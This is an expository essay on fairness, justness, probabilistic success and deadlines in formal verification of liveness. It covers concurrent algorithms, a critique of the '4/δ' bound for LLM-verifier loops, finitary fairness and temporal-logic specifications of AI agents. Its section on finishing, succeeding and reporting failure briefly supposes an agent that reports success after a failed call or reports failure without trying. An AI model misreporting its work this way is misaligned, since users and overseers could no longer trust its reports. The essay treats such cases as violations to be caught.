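A model checker that tests a liveness property often returns a run in which some process loops forever, and the user must decide whether that run is realistic. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal µ-Calculus Formulae* (Spronck, Luttik and Willemse, 2024) describes this problem in a tutorial for the model checker mCRL2. The tutorial examined Dekker's algorithm, an early method of preventing two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time. It dismissed one violating run as unfair without specifying the kind of fairness, and changed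 the formula to ignore that run. When the tool found another violating run, the tutorial switched to a different algorithm.

Spronck and colleagues wrote template formulas that make this choice explicit. The user specifies what counts as a violation, such as a request that never gets a response, lists the blocking actions, and chooses an assumption: progress, justness, weak fairness, strong fairness or hyperfairness. Hyperfairness requires an action to occur if it always remains reachable. Spronck and colleagues proved by hand that each formula has the intended meaning.

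Spronck and colleagues then tested whether every process that wants to enter its critical section in Dekker's algorithm eventually does so, assuming weak fairness between actions. The test failed at first because the model used the same label when either process read the same value from the same register. As with the two uploading agents, one process's action counted as the other's. The property held once they added the process's identity to each label and allowed processes to stay out of the competition for the critical section forever.

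The running example, a coffee machine, shows that whether an assumption rules out a run can depend on how actions are labelled. A customer can keep switching the machine between card and cash modes without ever paying. If "card" and "cash" are separate actions, neither stays possible throughout the run, so weak fairness allows it. If the modeller labels both "pay", paying stays possible, so weak fairness excludes the run. Justness also allows the run with separate labels, but with the shared label the result depends on whether the modeller decides that switching modes interferes with paying. The templates make such decisions visible, but the user still has to justify them.

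Checking strong fairness this way also takes a lot of computation, because the formula covers every non-empty set of non-blocking actions that might occur infinitely often. With 20 such actions, there are 1,048,575 sets. Spronck and colleagues consider the formula impractical for all but small models.

In *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers*, van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck (2026) used justness to check more than a dozen mutual exclusion algorithms like Dekker's. They considered even weak fairness too strong, because it might exclude runs that can happen. They modelled interference explicitly, in four versions ranging from memory where reads and writes never delay each other to memory where every access to a register excludes all others. The version where accesses overlap freely also needs a rule for what a read returns during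 a write. They used three such rules, which makes six memory models in total.

For each model, they checked that two threads are never in their critical sections at the same time, that some waiting thread eventually enters, and that every waiting thread eventually enters. They found violations in several algorithms and suggested repairs for some. The checks cover only three threads, so they would miss a fault that appears only with four or more. The method also requires a finite number of states, which ruled out Lamport's bakery algorithm.

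### What remains unsolved

Several of the ten research tasks in van Glabbeek's 2019 paper arise because standard theories treat systems with the same state-transition diagram as interchangeable. He compares two programs in which x and y start at 0. In program P, one process sets x to 1 while an independent process keeps adding 1 to y. Program Q is a single loop that, on each pass, either adds 1 to y or, if x is still 0, sets x to 1. Both programs have the same diagram. Justness guarantees that x will eventually become 1 in P, but it gives no such guarantee for Q, because the loop may add 1 to y on every pass.

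One task was therefore to find an equivalence that separates such programs. Van Glabbeek, Höfner and Wang proposed one in *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021). It matches the states of two systems and also tracks which possible actions correspond as the systems move. They proved that it preserves justness and that replacing part of a system with an equivalent part leaves the whole equivalent. *A Lean-Congruence Format for EP-Bisimilarity* (2023) addresses the related task of finding general rules for when such replacement is safe.

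The 2019 paper also shows that a common proof method can fail under justness. The method is to prove two systems equivalent by showing that both solve the same set of suitable equations. P and Q both solve such a set, even under a stricter equivalence that matches just runs only with just runs, but they are not equivalent under it. Van Glabbeek asks for either a different equivalence or new proof methods.

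Van Glabbeek also asks how to define justness when some actions have priority over others, and how to combine it with real time and probability. Another task concerns fair schedulers, the programs that are supposed to make fairness assumptions true. Verifying a scheduler by assuming fairness would be circular, but without that assumption, standard modelling languages can't describe a fair scheduler accurately. These languages can do so when extended to let a process read shared memory without delaying a write to it, and he asks how the different extensions compare.

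The last task is to prove packet delivery for real routing protocols. Assuming progress alone would allow two distant nodes to exchange messages forever while a packet elsewhere in the network never left its sender. Justness rules out this interference but assumes nothing about the links, so the theorem must still include the two conditions on them.

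## The case for replacing fairness with a probability of success

Engineers usually describe an unreliable tool by its success rate. Suppose each of the retrying agent's calls succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier results. The probability that the first n calls all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows if p is above 0. If p is 0.1, the chance that the first ten calls all fail is about 35%, and for the first hundred it is about 0.003%.

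The run that fails forever stays in the model, but its probability is 0, so the upload completes "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, give the example of flipping a fair coin until it lands heads. The coin could land tails forever, but the probability of that is ½ × ½ × ½ and so on, which is 0. This approach is appealing because people can estimate a success rate but can't observe fairness.

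### Fairness and positive probabilities guarantee the same goals

Assuming fairness and using a probability of success are closely related approaches. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes fairness as a stand-in for random choices with unknown probabilities. A fair scheduler reproduces the behavior that a random one shows with probability 1, using only the list of possible outcomes.

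Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that what they call probabilistic fairness guarantees the same goals as strong fairness of transitions, as long as no state has uncountably many outgoing transitions. Under probabilistic fairness, a goal is guaranteed if the system reaches it with probability 1 for every way of assigning positive probabilities to the transitions. Strong fairness of transitions assumes that any transition that becomes possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often. In a system with finitely many states, both guarantee exactly the always-reachable goals.

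The proof for fairness uses each state's distance from the goal, the smallest number of transitions needed to reach it. If the goal is always reachable, every distance is finite.

1. An infinite run through finitely many states visits some state infinitely often. Suppose that state is at distance 3.
2. Some transition leads from it to a state at distance 2. This transition is possible infinitely often, so strong fairness makes it happen infinitely often.
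3. The run therefore visits a state at distance 2 infinitely often. The same argument takes it to distance 1 and then to the goal.

If the goal is not always reachable, some partial run ends in a trap, and no feasible fairness assumption can help.

The distances to the goal can also be used when transitions have probabilities. Suppose no state is more than three transitions from the goal and no transition has a probability below 0.1. From any state, the system then has at least a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of reaching the goal within three steps. The chance that it has not reached the goal after m blocks of three steps is at most 0.999ᵐ, which approaches 0 as m grows. Different nonzero probabilities would change how long this takes but not the conclusion. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) contains a machine-checked proof of the general result, so a user can prove that the system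 reaches the goal with probability 1 by checking only which states can reach which.

In a finite system, assuming strong fairness of transitions to prove that an agent reaches a goal is no stronger than assuming that every transition has a positive probability. This helps to defend the fairness assumption only if the probabilities really are positive. If Alice has resolved never to answer Bob, the probability that she answers is zero.

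The match also holds only for goals of the form "eventually reach this state". *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) gives a counterexample with three states in a row. The system can move left or right from the middle, and it must return to the middle from either end. The goal is to be at the left end and there again two steps later. A run that repeats left, middle, right, middle forever uses every transition infinitely often, so it is strongly fair, but it never meets the goal. If the system chooses at random in the middle, it meets the goal with probability 1.

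A requirement that a flaky test suite pass twice in a row is similar, since fairness allows passes and failures to alternate forever. Adding the last result to the state makes a second pass a separate transition. Fairness then guarantees that transition, but only because it is a stronger assumption in the new model. Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning methods mistakenly relied on this kind of stronger assumption when they combined the system with a device that tracks progress towards the goal. The methods are correct for random environments but not for environments that are merely fair. *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (2024) reports a related error in work on population protocols, which model many simple devices that interact in pairs, and repairs it with a stronger notion of fairness.

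### When the chance of success shrinks

In the two-state diagram of the upload, every failure is the same transition, so its probability can't change from one call to the next. Real chances can change. Suppose the agent's chances shrink as Alice's chance of answering Bob did in the earlier example, so that attempt k succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1)². This gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Attempt k therefore fails with probability

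1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k(k + 2)/(k + 1)²

The chance that the first n attempts all fail is the product of these terms:

(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × … × n(n + 2)/(n + 1)² = ½ × (n + 2)/(n + 1)

Almost every factor cancels with a neighbour. The product is 3/4 after one attempt, about 55% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It approaches 1/2, which is the agent's chance of never succeeding.

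To include these probabilities, the diagram needs infinitely many states, one for each number of failures. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's general theorem covers such systems. Strong fairness of transitions guarantees a goal exactly when the goal is always reachable and every infinite path that avoids it contains a loop. The failing run has no loop, because the count of failures only grows. Strong fairness of transitions therefore doesn't guarantee the goal, just as it doesn't in the diagram with a separate state for each value of y. Fairness between actions treats all the successes as one action, so it would still guarantee the upload, even though the upload's probability is less than 1.

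Whether eventual success is certain depends on how fast the chance of success shrinks from one attempt to the next. Let hₖ be the chance that attempt k succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), even if the attempts influence one another. If no hₖ equals 1, this product approaches 0 exactly when the sum of the hₖ is infinite. In particular, the product approaches 0 if every hₖ is at least some fixed ε > 0, because it is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

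Without a floor on hₖ, eventual success can still be certain, but the expected number of attempts can be infinite. If hₖ is 1/(k + 1), the chance that the first n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0, but the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) distinguishes finite expected running time from termination with probability 1, including under strong fairness.

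Methods for proving that random programs stop often require a minimum probability of progress. McIver and colleagues describe an older rule that adapts the ranks used for ordinary programs. The rank must stay between two fixed limits, and each pass through the loop must lower it with probability at least ε. If the rank can fall at most H times, the program always has at least an εᴴ chance of stopping within H passes. More generally, *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) notes that a program stops with probability 1 if every state it can reach has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of leading to a stop.

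The floor has to apply to the probability of reaching the goal, because a floor on the probability of each step is not enough. Suppose each of an agent's edits removes one bug with probability 1/3 and adds one with probability 2/3, and the agent starts with one bug. Let r be the probability that it ever lowers the count by one. The first edit does this with probability 1/3. Otherwise the program has two bugs and the agent has to lower the count by one twice, so r = 1/3 + (2/3)r². The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the smaller is the actual probability. A bug-free program is always reachable and each outcome of an edit has a probability of at least 1/3, but half the time the agent never reaches a bug-free program.

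Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example of a program with an upward drift, and observe that fairness can force an occasional decrease but can't overcome the trend. Nazeri and colleagues found the same limit in systems whose states vary continuously, such as a controlled vehicle. Each exact next state in these systems typically has probability 0, so they apply fairness to small regions instead of single states. They proved that random disturbances satisfy this assumption with probability 1, because whenever a region is within reach, the chance of visiting it is at least some fixed positive amount. But fairness guarantees fewer goals than the probabilities do, because it depends only on which disturbances can occur, not on their average direction.

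A limit on the number of bugs would make the system finite, and the agent would then clear the last bug with probability 1. With a limit of 20, this would take 3,145,725 edits on average.

### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply the probabilistic approach to a language model working with a verifier, a program that checks whether code meets its specification. The process has four stages: the model generates code, the code must compile, the system has to find loop invariants (statements that remain true before and after each pass through a loop), and a solver tries to prove the code correct.

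Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ, and otherwise the system tries that stage again. Let E be the expected number of attempts for one stage. The system makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − δ, repeats the stage, so E = 1 + (1 − δ)E. This gives E = 1/δ, so the four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. If δ is above 0, the system finishes with probability 1.

The same assumptions give the whole distribution. The system is unfinished after k attempts exactly when at most three of them have succeeded, which has probability

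Σ C(k, i) δⁱ(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. The table applies these formulas to two values of δ and to a mix in which 90% of tasks have δ = 0.3 and 10% have δ = 0.

| Tasks | Expected attempts | Attempts by which 99% finish | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.3 | 13.3 | 30 | 0% |
| δ = 0.05 | 80 | 198 | 0% |
| 90% with δ = 0.3, 10% with δ = 0 | infinite | none | 10% |

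Putting an average into the formula hides the problem with the mix. The average δ is 0.27, and 4/0.27 is a reassuring 14.8 attempts.

Two statements in the paper need correcting. Dantas and colleagues call 4/δ a "worst-case ceiling", but in their model it is the average number of attempts. When δ is 0.3, about 42% of runs need more than 13 attempts. They also state that the chance of being unfinished after k attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. This is true for one stage, but with four stages the chance also has a factor that grows like k³, so no constant is large enough for every k. For δ = 0.3 and k = 30, the constant in their proof gives a bound of about 0.03%, but the true chance is about 0.93%. Someone who used their bound to set a timeout would see far more timeouts than expected.

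### The premises that replace fairness

The theorem has no explicit fairness assumption, but three premises about δ do the same work.

- **δ is above 0 on every task.** This excludes traps. The model doesn't allow the system to go back to an earlier stage, so if the generated code compiles but contains a bug, no number of attempts at the final proof can honestly succeed.
- **δ stays constant.** This excludes shrinking chances like Alice's. A language model's chances may fall as its context, the text it works from, fills up.
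- **δ doesn't depend on past failures.** This excludes an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake.

Even if every task meets the last two premises, a task's failures are evidence about which kind of task it is when tasks differ. In the mix above, a task still unfinished after 30 attempts has a 92% chance of being hopeless, but the formula for δ = 0.3 would still predict up to 13.3 more attempts.

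The single δ is easy to replace with a separate one for each stage, because the expected total number of attempts is then the sum of 1/δ over the stages. Three stages at 0.3 and one at 0.05 take an expected 30 attempts, 20 of them at the weakest stage. Improving that stage matters most, which is hidden if δ is averaged over the stages.

Dantas and colleagues support their range of δ with published results, but at least two of these are not success rates for a single attempt. They list 0.479 as the single-attempt success rate of Baldur, a system that generates proofs. *Baldur* (Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues, 2023) reports that figure as the share of theorems proved with 64 samples per theorem. With 16 samples, the share was 42.2%. If every theorem had the same chance per sample and the samples were independent, the 16-sample result would imply a share of about 89% with 64 samples.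 Some theorems must have been much harder than others, or later samples must have added little. First and colleagues noticed that the basic version of their system tended to produce copies of the same proof.

The other figure is a 0.78 chance of finding a loop invariant on the first attempt, but *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) reports 78% as the share of problems solved. In one experiment, GPT-4o solved 27% of the problems with 10 responses per problem and 49% with 50. Models repaired at most 16% of failed invariants, so the chance of success may change after a failure. Current models are much stronger than those in these two studies, but a higher share of solved problems still wouldn't give the chance of success per attempt on each problem.

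### What the 90,000 trials tested

Dantas and colleagues report that all of their 90,000 trials reached verification and that the average number of attempts closely matched 4/δ. For each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, a program drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the distribution the theorem assumes and added up each set. The trials involved no language model or verifier, and together they took about 0.1 seconds of processor time.

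The simulations check the arithmetic and the random number generator. They can't test whether δ is positive, constant or independent of past failures, because the program generates numbers with these properties. The 100% success rate was also almost certain in advance, because a trial counted as successful if it took at most 1,000 attempts, and even at δ = 0.1 the chance of exceeding that is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real models are future work, but they still conclude that such systems "will virtually always converge", which the simulations don't support.

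To handle drift, they treat δ as an average and propose a monitor that tracks the recent success rate. If the rate falls below 0.3, the system would clear the model's context or raise its sampling temperature, which makes its outputs more varied. They argue that the process then consists of segments with a constant δ, so the theorem applies to each. They did not test this proposal.

The argument about segments needs a single positive lower bound on δ that holds across all of them. Clearing the context between segments is reasonable, since it might stop earlier mistakes from influencing later attempts, but it doesn't guarantee such a bound. In Alice's case, each call is a segment with its own positive δ, and Bob still has only an even chance of getting through. A short window is also not enough to tell a hard task from an impossible one, because at δ = 0.05, twenty attempts in a row fail 36%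 of the time.

### What a measured probability adds

Assuming a probability of success, p, has an advantage over assuming fairness when p is given a number. A claim only that p is positive can fail as silently as a fairness assumption, because p may be so small that no log of failures is strong evidence against the claim. If p is 0.0001, for example, a thousand attempts have a 90% chance of all failing.

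By contrast, a claim that every attempt has at least a 0.3 probability of success, whatever happened before, can be tested while the agent is still running. If the claim were true, thirteen straight failures would have a probability below 1%, so a developer who saw them would have good reason to investigate. With a minimum of 0.05, it takes 90 straight failures to reach that threshold. Such evidence never refutes the claim with certainty. A minimum probability also limits the expected number of attempts needed to succeed and the chance of exceeding any given number.

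To justify a minimum probability of success, developers have to measure success rates separately for each stage and kind of task, and compare first attempts with attempts that follow many failures. They also need to estimate how many tasks are hopeless, which is hard because a hopeless task and a very difficult one produce the same log.

Completion within a fixed number of attempts is easier to measure directly. Suppose an agent finishes all of 100 randomly chosen tasks within 200 attempts each. Its developers can say with 95% confidence that another task of the same kind has at least a 97% chance of finishing within 200 attempts. This conclusion requires later tasks and conditions to resemble the tested ones, but it doesn't require δ to be constant or attempts to be independent. It gives no assurance about what happens after attempt 200.

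## The case for stating a deadline

Developers can also write a limit on attempts into the requirement, so that the upload must complete within five calls rather than eventually. Dijkstra's *Position Paper on "Fairness"* contains the basic argument for such a limit, although he used it only to reject fairness. He treated a programming language as a contract between programmers and the implementer who makes their programs run, and called an obligation "void" if nobody could detect a failure to meet it. His example, which has the same structure as the retrying agent, is a loop that may print any number of zeros but must then print a one and stop. An implementer could supply a version that prints zeros forever, and no customer could prove a breach. If the contract allowed at most a thousand zeros, a customer could prove a breach as soon as the loop printed one more.

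### How a monitor detects a missed deadline

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, write F≤k p for "p holds now or within the next k steps". This is shorthand for a formula that uses only X p, meaning "p holds at the next step". For the retrying agent and k = 5, the formula F≤5 done is

done ∨ X(done ∨ X(done ∨ X(done ∨ X(done ∨ X done))))

The formula refers to six states, the one before the first call and the one after each of the five calls. If all five calls fail, all six states are *waiting* and no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the monitor's verdict becomes *false* at state k + 1, here the sixth. If any of them succeeds, the verdict becomes *true*. The monitor always reaches a definite verdict within five calls, whereas its verdict on F done could stay undecided forever.

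F≤5 done is a safety property because a finite record is enough to prove any violation. The monitor needs only a counter and a way to tell whether the upload has succeeded. This simple check can cover a whole task. By contrast, existing run-time monitors for AI agents provide guarantees only for single steps or short horizons, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026).

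A limit on steps doesn't help if a step never ends. If an agent's fourth call hangs, the counter stays at three and the monitor never reports anything. A ten-minute limit would catch this, as long as the monitor has its own clock that keeps running. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes this condition explicit by defining safety relative to an assumption such as the progress of time.

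### Where an unlimited wait comes from

In a model with finitely many states, an unlimited wait for a goal is a sign that the guarantee depends on a fairness assumption. If a system with N states reaches its goal on every run, assuming progress but not fairness, it always does so in fewer than N steps.

To prove this, suppose some run has not reached the goal after N − 1 steps. Counting the starting state, it has made N visits to non-goal states. At least one of the system's N states is a goal state, so there are at most N − 1 non-goal states, and the run must have visited one of them twice. The system can repeat the steps between those two visits forever and never reach the goal, which contradicts the assumption.

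The retrying agent has two states. Without a fairness assumption, it reaches *done* on every run only if its first call always succeeds. Anyone who claims that the upload always completes, but may take any number of calls, must have excluded the run in which every call fails. If the agent instead gives up after five failures, the model has seven states: five for waiting after zero to four failures, one for success and one for giving up. The agent then stops within five calls on every run, even without a fairness assumption.

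A deadline is a safety property, and assuming fairness never makes a broken safety property hold, so fairness can't help prove a deadline. Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadj and colleagues (2024) found a related result for requirements about what happens infinitely often, in *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas*. Checking only the fair runs against such requirements is normally easier than checking all runs. When the requirements also limit how long the waits can be, the two checks always give the same answer, and checking only the fair runs is no longer easier.

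The lemma applies only to goals of the form "eventually reach this state". Kupferman and colleagues give a counterexample for goals of the form "from some point on, always". Suppose an agent's tests pass, and the agent may at any time make one change that breaks them for a single step, after which they pass forever. The tests eventually pass for good on every run, without any fairness assumption. But the agent can delay the change for any number of steps, so there is no fixed number of steps by which the tests pass for good on every run.

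Models with infinitely many states can also have unlimited waits without a fairness assumption. A program that picks any whole number in one step and then counts down to zero always stops, but the number of steps it takes has no upper bound, because the first step has infinitely many possible outcomes. If a system always stops, has one starting state, and has finitely many possible outcomes at each step, König's lemma guarantees a bound, even if the system has infinitely many states.

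### Known bounds, unknown bounds and no bounds

Suppose the agent uploads one report after another, and the number of failed calls before each success doubles: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This run satisfies some guarantees and violates others.

- **A known bound.** If the requirement allows at most 100 failures in a row, the eighth report violates it. Its 101st failure is the 235th call of the run, and a monitor can report the violation then.
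- **An unknown bound.** Someone might claim only that the number of failures in a row never exceeds some limit, without giving the limit. The claim is false here because the waits eventually exceed every number.
- **No bound.** Every report eventually arrives, so the run satisfies an ordinary "eventually" guarantee for each report. Success also happens infinitely often, so the run is fair.

The claim about an unknown bound is false, but no log can refute it, because every finite log is consistent with some limit. After a wait of 128 failures, a defender of the claim can say the limit is 200, and after 256, that it is 300. The steady doubling is a good reason for suspicion, but the claim can still fail as silently as a fairness assumption.

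For a single upload, "completes within some unknown number of calls" means the same as "eventually completes", because any upload that completes does so after some number of calls. An unknown bound makes the claim stronger only when the same bound must hold across repeated requests or many runs.

### Finitary fairness

Alur and Henzinger argue in *Finitary Fairness* (1998) that ordinary fairness is weaker than it needs to be, because it allows runs like the doubling one that no ordinary scheduler would produce. Finitary weak fairness, which they first proposed in 1994, requires each run to have some number k such that no action stays possible for more than k steps in a row without happening. In the strong version, any stretch of the run in which an action is possible k times must include that action. Neither version requires anyone to know k, which can differ between runs.

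They justify the assumption by how people build schedulers. A scheduler that makes no random choices and has a fixed amount of memory has some finite number m of internal states. If it could pass over a waiting process more than m times in a row, it would return to an earlier internal state without having run the process, and could repeat that loop forever. A scheduler that is always fair can't do this, so it never makes a process wait more than m turns. The lemma uses the same argument. A proof that assumes finitary fairness therefore covers every fair scheduler of this kind. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* adopts the same idea for programs that make random choices.

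The assumption also fits separate processors. If one processor needs at least 1 millisecond per step and another needs at most 50, the first can complete at most 50 steps during one step of the second. Alur and Henzinger proved that a run is finitarily weakly fair exactly when some choice of positive minimum and finite maximum step times allows it. Assuming finitary fairness is thus equivalent to assuming that speed limits exist but are unknown, as Dwork and colleagues did for message delays and processor speeds in one version of their consensus model.

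Finitary fairness usually fails when behaviour is random. If a scheduler tosses a fair coin to choose between two processes, its run is fair with probability 1, but the probability that its waits are bounded is 0, because arbitrarily long streaks of heads keep appearing. The same is true of an agent that uploads reports forever if each call succeeds with probability 0.3. Finitary fairness is therefore a reasonable assumption about schedulers but not about tools that fail at random. Alur and Henzinger also note that it doesn't cover processors whose speeds drift apart without limit, and they suggest letting the bound grow with time in such cases. The doubling run satisfies a version in which the bound grows in proportion to the time elapsed, because each wait is about as long as everything before it.

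Finitary fairness makes some proofs simpler. In one of their examples, put in terms of an agent, the agent first adds any number of items to a to-do list, then works through the list, possibly idling between items. Weak fairness guarantees that it finishes but gives no limit on the number of steps. Under finitary fairness with bound b, the agent adds at most b items, takes one step to switch to working, and idles at most b times before completing each item. It therefore takes at most

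b + 1 + b(b + 1) = (b + 1)²

steps, or 121 if b is 10. Alur and Henzinger's general method adds b to the program as a variable with an unknown starting value, along with counters that stop any action from waiting longer than b. The changed program stops on all its runs exactly when the original stops on its finitarily fair ones. An ordinary rank that falls at every step is then enough for the proof.

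For programs with finitely many states, finitary and ordinary fairness guarantee the same temporal-logic properties. If a fair run violates such a property, some fair run violates it while repeating a loop forever. That run has a bound, so it also satisfies finitary fairness.

### What an unknown bound does for consensus

The consensus problem, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved unsolvable under ordinary fairness, can be solved under finitary fairness. Alur and Henzinger showed this with an existing protocol for processes that share memory. The protocol runs in rounds, and a process that prefers the value v in round r does the following:

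1. It marks v as a candidate for the round.
2. If the round's result slot is empty, it writes v there.
3. If no process has marked the other value, it decides on v.
4. Otherwise it runs through an empty loop r times, adopts the value now in the slot, and starts the next round.

Two processes with different preferences can both find the slot empty. One may write its value, finish the loop and adopt that value before the other finishes writing. The slower process then overwrites the slot and adopts its own value, so the two processes still disagree in the next round. Under ordinary fairness, this can happen in every round.

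Under finitary fairness, once r is larger than the unknown bound, every process that is still running takes at least one step during another's empty loop. The slower process therefore writes to the slot before the faster one reads it, and both adopt the same value. The protocol waits longer in each round until the wait is long enough, without ever determining the bound.

This protocol works no matter how many processes crash, and no two processes decide differently even if the timing assumption is false. But the round number must be able to grow without limit. Alur and Henzinger proved that no protocol with finite memory can solve the problem under the timing assumption, even for two processes.

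### One bound for every run

Finitary fairness allows each run its own bound, but someone who operates a thousand agents may want one bound for all of them. Kupferman and colleagues observed that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some number of steps", and created PROMPT-LTL, a logic with a "prompt eventually" operator that has this meaning. A system satisfies a PROMPT-LTL formula if there is a single k for which every run satisfies the formula when "prompt eventually" is replaced by "within k steps".

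Under finitary fairness applied to *succeed*, the retrying agent is guaranteed to complete the upload eventually but not promptly, because for every k there is a run in which it fails k + 1 times before succeeding.

Kupferman and colleagues check a prompt requirement without trying each value of k in turn. They divide each run into alternating green and red blocks and require every promised event to arrive within two blocks. If each block has at most k steps, no wait exceeds 2k. To refute the requirement, they search for a run that breaks this rule and repeats a state within every block. The system can go around each of those loops any number of times, so the wait can exceed any proposed bound. This check is in the same worst-case complexity class as checking an ordinary temporal formula.

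Even when a bound provably exists, it may be too large to be useful. Kupferman and colleagues describe a requirement that a binary counter promptly reach its highest value. A 40-bit counter takes about 1.1 trillion steps to do so.

Some requirements become impossible to meet when "eventually" changes to "promptly". In another of their examples, put in everyday terms, a status light must stay on while a user is active, go off the first time the user pauses, and from some point on stay on for good. A controller can meet this requirement by switching the light off only once, at the first pause. But it can't guarantee that the light will be on for good within any fixed time, because the user decides when to pause. An agent that must wait for a person's approval has the same problem.

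### Deadlines in real time

Alur and Dill (1990), in *Automata For Modeling Real-Time Systems*, introduced automata that can express constant limits on the time between events. Each event has a time stamp, so a model can require a response within 30 seconds however many steps happen in between. *Bounded Response*, an entry in a catalogue of specification patterns, gives the general formula

G(φ ⇒ F≤τ ψ)

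which means that whenever φ holds, ψ must hold within the next τ units of time. In its example, a machine that detects a malfunction must inform the user within 11 time units.

Timing constraints can make verification much harder. Alur and Henzinger proved that an algorithm can check a finite-state system for all minimum and maximum step times at once, if the requirement doesn't mention time. But if each step must always take the same unknown amount of time, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

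### Objections to deadlines

Proving a deadline requires an assumption about speed or failures. To prove that the upload succeeds within five calls, someone has to assume, for example, that the server never rejects five calls in a row. This assumption fails the feasibility test, because after five rejections in a row, no continuation can satisfy it. It is much stronger than fairness, but also clearer, since anyone can ask why the server couldn't reject a fifth call.

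Such numbers may not carry over to other hardware. *Finitary Winning in omega-Regular Games* gives two strengths of guarantees without a bound: they don't depend on how finely the model divides an action into steps, and they avoid complicated time limits. If a developer splits each call into sending a request and receiving an answer, five calls become ten steps, and F≤5 done becomes a stricter requirement. Counting calls or minutes instead of steps in the model avoids this problem. To handle differences in hardware, developers can still prove once that the algorithm finishes under fairness, then set and test a deadline for each installation.

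Often nobody knows the right deadline in advance. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) makes this point about systems that a computer builds from a specification. It proposes requiring that response times have some bound, without specifying its value, which at least prevents them from growing without limit from one request to the next. This is sensible at the design stage. Once the system exists, its developers can measure response times and replace the unknown bound with a number.

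The number chosen for a deadline may still be wrong. If each call succeeds with probability 0.05, a limit of five calls abandons 77% of uploads, though each would succeed with probability 1 if the agent kept trying. A sharp limit can also seem arbitrary. *Concurrent games and semi-random determinacy* (2018) notes how odd it is to accept a wait of b time units but refuse b + 1. It considers alternatives such as limiting the number of unresolved requests at any time, or setting an acceptable response time and limiting the number of missed deadlines. A limit on unresolved requests alone would let a single request wait forever, so combining it with a response time is safer.

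People can discover that a deadline is wrong, which is the best reply to the worry about setting one badly. If a deadline is too short, the record will show runs missing it, and developers can let some of those runs continue to see how many succeed. A false fairness assumption produces no comparable evidence that it is false.

### Finishing, succeeding and reporting failure

An agent can meet some deadlines by giving up. Dijkstra noticed a similar loophole in his own example, where an implementer could satisfy "any number of zeros" by never printing a zero. Whether giving up counts as meeting the deadline depends on which of three promises the deadline applies to.

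- **Finishes by k:** F≤k stopped
- **Succeeds by k:** F≤k done
- **Succeeds or reports failure by k:** F≤k (done ∨ failure reported)

The table applies each promise to the upload with a limit of five calls. Stopping or reporting right after a call counts as part of that call's step.

| What happens | Finishes by 5 | Succeeds by 5 | Succeeds or reports failure by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third call succeeds and the agent stops | kept | kept | kept |
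| Five calls fail; the agent reports this and stops | kept | broken | kept |
| Two calls fail and the agent stops without a report | kept | broken | broken |
| One call fails; the agent reports success and stops | kept | broken | broken |
| Five calls fail and the sixth succeeds | broken | broken | broken |

Developers can guarantee that an agent finishes, whatever the server does, by enforcing a budget. A step limit by itself guarantees only this. Guaranteeing that the agent succeeds requires an assumption about the server. If each call independently succeeds with probability 0.3, for example, five calls will all fail 17% of the time.

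The promise to succeed or report failure is usually the most useful one a developer can make, because it doesn't depend on the server and the user still finds out when something has gone wrong. But an agent could keep this promise by reporting failure without making a single call, so it needs a safety requirement that forbids reporting failure before the agent has made all five attempts. Another safety requirement should forbid false completions, and someone has to check for these on the server.

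A failure report can be wrong too. If the server stores the file but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees a failed call. A user who trusts the report may upload the file again and create a duplicate. A more accurate report would state that the agent could not confirm the upload. If the agent hangs, it can't report anything, so a separate program with its own clock has to send the report.

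## What formal specifications of AI agents assume about tools, schedulers and people

Researchers have begun to write specifications of AI agents in temporal logic, including guarantees that something eventually happens. Such a guarantee often holds only if a tool, a scheduler or a person behaves as assumed. It matters whether the specification states this assumption and whether anyone is responsible for making it true.

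### Thirty properties of a host agent

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. In their example, a user wants a financial planner to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent invests the money. Allegrini et al. define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task, and leave checking real code against them to future work.

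The properties here are written in CTL, a temporal logic for systems whose future can branch. CTL adds A ("on every path") and E ("on some path") to the operators G and F. A2A is a protocol for calling other agents, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is one for calling tools.

| Category | Promise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Every request eventually gets a response | AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H) |
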